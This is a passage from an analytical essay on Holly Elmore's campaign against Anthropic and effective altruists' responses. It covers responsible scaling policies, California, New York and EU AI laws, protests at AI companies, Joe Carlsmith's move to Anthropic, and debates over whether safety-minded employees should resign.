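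Even the simpler question about weapons proved hard to answer. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but could not show that it was low either. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could be early enough to prevent serious danger and clear enough to persuade governments to act.

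This weakens RSPs as a route to a pause, because an if-then commitment works only if people can tell when its condition has been met. The treaty Elmore proposes avoids this problem at first, since it could halt large training runs without proof that a particular model was dangerous. But it would still need a test for danger to decide when training could safely resume.

### The fight over SB 1047

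In 2024, California's legislature considered turning promises like Anthropic's into law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Elmore told Shapira that lobbyists from OpenAI and Anthropic had argued for a threshold of $500 million in damage, or, she thought, 500 deaths, before a company could be held accountable. But Wiener's bill already included the $500 million figure in its definition of critical harm when he introduced it, and it referred to mass casualties without giving a number. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support it if legislators made certain changes.

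But Elmore is right that Anthropic tried to limit when the state could punish a company. It mainly asked California to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for the state to prescribe good practice. Legislators accepted several of its suggestions and removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain of this.

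Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that companies' own promises made a law unnecessary, so the veto is poor evidence that RSPs took the place of regulation. Anthropic's response to the bill is better evidence for Elmore, because a year after promising to stop if its safeguards fell behind, the company asked for a law that gave the state less power to make it keep such promises.

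### Can any of the laws stop a model?

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, with Anthropic's support. It makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company therefore breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, which was not the case with RSPs in 2023. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

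The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it close to SB 53. The signed law gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither state requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

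The European Union's AI Act goes further. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. A code of practice explains how they can comply, and companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is close to an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and Article 93 of the Act lets it order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would apply only to the European market, so it would not by itself stop a company from training the same model in California.

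Williams and Freund write that safety frameworks like Anthropic's, which 11 other companies had adopted by early 2026, served as a foundation for all three laws. That supports the second step of Hubinger's plan. The California and New York laws adopted the documents and the reporting, but left out what Hubinger cared about most, an outside authority that could block a company from scaling. Karnofsky agrees that governments have not come close to requiring companies to pause under set conditions.

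He has also noticed that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. This helps explain why RSPs led to laws about publishing safety plans, and it suggests that RSPs may also limit later laws. If legislators copy company practice, Anthropic made it harder to pass a law requiring a pause when it gave up its own promise to pause.

Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. Amodei called for a federal law in his November 2026 essay. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, leaked in October, would have overridden a good deal of state law. It was stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,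 judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of the state laws it would have replaced.

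## What have Elmore and other protesters done about Anthropic, and how have effective altruists replied?

PauseAI US has left little public record of protesting at Anthropic. Elmore told Shapira that the group had held small protests at AI company buildings in San Francisco, some of which he attended, but she gave no dates and did not say how many were at Anthropic. Other people organised the best-documented protests at Anthropic's headquarters.

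### Outside the headquarters

The fullest account of how Elmore runs a protest concerns OpenAI. It appears in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a thread of forum posts that she began in 2022 and has added to since. She writes that each protest has a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, and usually a "small ask" taken from the news. On February 12, 2024, the small ask was for OpenAI to reverse a change it had made to its usage policy shortly before news of a Pentagon contract. Her press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, its statement of guiding principles. She corrected the error and went ahead with the protest.

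Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought that even the corrected message misled people. He said OpenAI was only developing cybersecurity tools with the military and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He wanted effective altruists to find a way to prevent such mistakes. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need EA's approval.

Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI cofounder whom Elmore had expelled from PauseAI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. The strike was not a PauseAI US action. Two weeks into it, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described him as one of three men refusing food in the two cities. He continued for 30 days, according to the news site Futurism.

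A group called Stop the AI Race organised the two marches of 2026, and members of PauseAI took part. In March, the marchers rallied at Anthropic, then went on to OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Elmore was among the speakers. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then. The second march, on July 11, went from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. Estimates of its size differ.

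Protesters marched in July to ask the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the other major companies credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined because he admired this demand, as he explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). He would not have joined a march against AI in general.

This is an if-then commitment that depends on what rivals do instead of what a model can do. Anthropic would give up nothing as long as one rival refused, so it is a good test of whether the company would stop once everyone else had. It is also weaker than the treaty Elmore wants, which would bind companies whether or not their chief executives agreed.

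### Naming names

Elmore also publicly criticises individuals who work for Anthropic or speak well of it. She told Shapira that polite questions don't work, because an employee asked whether he has considered the dangers will say he has been thinking about AI safety for ten years, then repeat the company's reasons for building AI. She prefers to hit people "in a sensitive place" and make them examine themselves. She expects good people to care more about the consequences of their work than about the insult.

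Elmore's targets include Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's values. Elmore asks why one person or company should get to choose the values of a system that may become more powerful than any government. Shapira replied that Askell leads a team and can take other people's views into account. He complained instead that Anthropic's attention to Claude's personality leads people to think a pleasant character today will keep a much more powerful system safe.

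In a 2026 blog post, "Holly's basilisk", Elmore gave AI company employees a selfish reason to quit. The title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes anyone who did not help build it. In Elmore's version, people do the punishing. She argues that if a pause averts disaster, the public may want a reckoning like the Nuremberg trials for people who knowingly put everyone at risk. Those trials convicted Nazi leaders of crimes against humanity, a category that did not exist in law when they committed them.

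She told Shapira that prison would be just, but she rejected vigilante justice and was not proposing a particular law. She also thought prosecutors might offer leniency in return for help making AI safe. Shapira did not think punishing people retroactively was important to the strategy. He wanted legislators to ban the work and punish anyone who did it afterwards.

### The "sellout"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he led a team that studied how AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. Elmore responded on Twitter with "Sellout" and called his explanation "grade A cope".

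She later told Shapira that he had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it. She was angry that people congratulated him for his honesty, as if admitting to the harm made it acceptable. She thinks he joined because working on Claude was the most exciting thing he could do and nobody would punish him for it.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was joining Anthropic partly because designing the character of an AI system was an unprecedented problem that suited his skills. After years of writing about frontier AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see how they worked. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a frontier company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour and credibly support regulation. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic,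 but noted that a fair comparison must include what its staff would be doing instead.

He also thought he could do good at Anthropic even if the company did harm overall. One of his examples was Evan Hubinger, whose safety work there he considered clearly worthwhile. Elmore cites Hubinger as a counterexample because he stayed after Anthropic abandoned the commitments he had helped write.

Carlsmith agrees with Elmore about a great deal. He put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He said no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might do it anyway, an argument Elmore calls "the Anthropic defense". He noted that people can misuse this argument when they just want "to be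 part of the action", which is almost exactly what she accuses him of. We can't tell from his essay or her reading of his character which of them is right about his motives.

He raised an objection to the job itself, that a better description of how Claude should behave is little help if the real danger comes from AI systems that don't behave as described. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. He also acknowledged that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

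The best evidence for calling Carlsmith a "sellout" is what he said about money. A reader asked why he would accept Anthropic shares, since he would lose a lot if he advised the company that it was unsafe to continue. Carlsmith agreed this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to keep the shares for the time being because they were worth too much to turn down casually. He wanted some of the money for donations, but he also mentioned his own security and his family. He said he would reconsider as he learned more about the role, and would leave if he came to think joining had been a mistake.

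### Friends, funders and shares

Elmore thinks effective altruists forgive choices like Carlsmith's because Anthropic has become central to their community. It employs their friends, offers the most desirable jobs, and is led by people who came from EA. She told Shapira that people in AI safety think of Anthropic as the most powerful friend at the table, and that nobody wants to admit depending on it.

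She compares this to regulatory capture, in which those meant to check an industry come to share its interests and outlook. Her example is a bank regulator who has an office in the bank, makes all his friends there, and starts to think of himself as a colleague. She applied the term to Zvi Mowshowitz. By her account, she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping its commitments, and he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." But he did write about it, and harshly, so he is a poor example of a commentator whose sympathies keep him quiet.

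Many of the connections she describes are real, including Karnofsky's career and his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Elmore says Dario Amodei was the 63rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which helped start the EA movement and commits signers to giving away at least a tenth of their income. She says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons for not funding work on a pause, while its safety programmes trained people who mostly ended up at AI companies. She has a personal stake in this dispute, since she has complained that EA funders turned down her own applications because they disliked protests.

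Some of her details are wrong. She said that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder who finances Coefficient Giving, gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. But Anthropic raised only $124 million in its first funding round, which was led by Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn and included Moskovitz among several other investors. She may have been thinking of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had close ties to EA through its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

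Her account of Karnofsky's career also omits his move to a think tank between leaving the funder and joining Anthropic. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer much involved in making grants.

She also said Anthropic makes people sign the same kinds of non-disparagement agreements that caused an outcry at OpenAI. OpenAI had linked its agreements to shares that employees had already earned, and it released most former staff from the agreements in May 2024, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Anthropic said it had never put anyone's earned shares at risk this way, but admitted it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. One former employee said his agreement had forbidden him to mention that it existed.

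Anthropic said in 2024 that it was removing these terms, and that anyone who had signed them could say so. Elmore is right that the company used to do this, but she gave no evidence that it still does. She is wrong that people ignore the subject, since Carlsmith listed the secret agreements among the criticisms of Anthropic he addressed.

Her general argument is stronger now that Anthropic's shares are so valuable. Some of its employees plan to give away billions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and Coefficient Giving is among the organisations that could receive much of the money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Semafor also cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in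 new philanthropic assets.

Anthropic adds to its employees' donations. One employee, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, said that the company gives three shares for every one that a relatively early employee donates, on up to half of the employee's holding. If such an employee donated half of a $10 million holding, charities would receive shares worth $20 million, or $10 million if the price halved. Any AI safety group that expects such gifts has a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if none of its staff own shares.

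Another employee commenting on the essay thought that shares had little effect on his judgement, and that he was more biased by his colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and the feeling of being in the know. His comment supports Elmore's belief that friendship and status matter, but it cannot show that people with these biases are wrong about Anthropic.

### What effective altruists say back

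In June 2025 Elmore wrote that EA had "a serious courage problem". She said she could respect a different theory of how to reduce the risk, but she was disappointed by the fear she saw in people when they considered opposing AI companies or losing the legitimacy that came from associating with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, agreed with the gist of this. He said he had struggled with courage himself, especially while he worked there. He said the companies had made it cool to race and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone, and he thought money, status and peer pressure affected even people who believed they were immune.

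A forum member called Denkenberger thought Elmore was blaming a whole community for the views of a minority. He guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause, at least for now, but also opposed racing and the companies' resistance to regulation. He asked whether anyone had seen a poll, and nobody in the thread produced one. Elmore replied that the influential members in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, including those who worked for Anthropic, had let her down. If she is right about who has the influence, a poll of ordinary members would not address her complaint.

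They also disagreed about Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Denkenberger had cited as an opponent of a pause. Elmore said Shulman had told her he opposed only unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not ask for. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman at length. Shulman had said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, which supports Elmore's reading. But he had also said a pause would do much more good later, and an early one would use up political support better spent on alignment research and government supervision of AI companies. His disagreement with her about timing is serious and does not depend on whether effective altruists are brave.

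Chris Leong, another forum member, agreed that many people lacked courage, particularly in AI governance, but doubted that comments like hers would change them. He wrote that shouting at people works better when someone has sketched out a clear, realistic path for them to follow, and that otherwise it mostly creates strife. Elmore does give employees a clear first step by asking them to resign. It is less clear what she wants from a grantmaker or policy researcher who does not work for an AI company but needs to stay on good terms with one.

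Shapira admires Elmore's willingness to say that taking a job at an AI company is wrong, and thinks this has made it easier for others to say so. But he objects when she guesses at people's motives. She claimed that Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, really wanted to work at Anthropic and could not get in, and Shapira pointed out that she did not know this. He thinks critics should give people the benefit of the doubt in public, because two people can behave the same way for opposite reasons. He also warned that a wrong guess gives people an excuse to ignore her better arguments.

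Elmore replied that "the benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on." People and companies do misrepresent their motives, and she thinks a rule against saying so helps them hide it. But her argument against working at Anthropic does not depend on guesses about motives, because if building frontier models is wrong, it is wrong for a sincere employee too.

She also told Shapira about a private argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field of AI alignment and, like her, now wants an international treaty. By her account, he compared calling out employees to executing prisoners of war, and disliked what he saw as a habit of punishing anyone who would not go along. She says he told her, "I'm afraid what you will do if you have power in my movement." She answered that AI company employees are not prisoners, and that she was only using words to shame them for something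 they were still doing.

### Leave, or stay and push?

Shapira suggested a compromise in which people could join Anthropic only on certain conditions, such as being free to say publicly that they work there and that somebody should stop the company. If enough recruits insisted on the same terms, they could bargain like a union.

Elmore liked the idea to some extent. She suspects that Anthropic already does some things to keep its employees happy, and said its statements about the option to pause might be an example. This complicates her advice to resign, because if uneasy employees can get the company to talk about pausing, they have some influence that they would lose by leaving. She could reply that the company has only talked about pausing.

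In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The resignation shows that an employee can have a large effect by leaving, though people probably listened partly because Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

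Amodei published his first essay on slowing down the same month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was pressure from staff, so the essay is not good evidence that staff changed the company's position. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and still said publicly that he put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which supported Elmore's advice.
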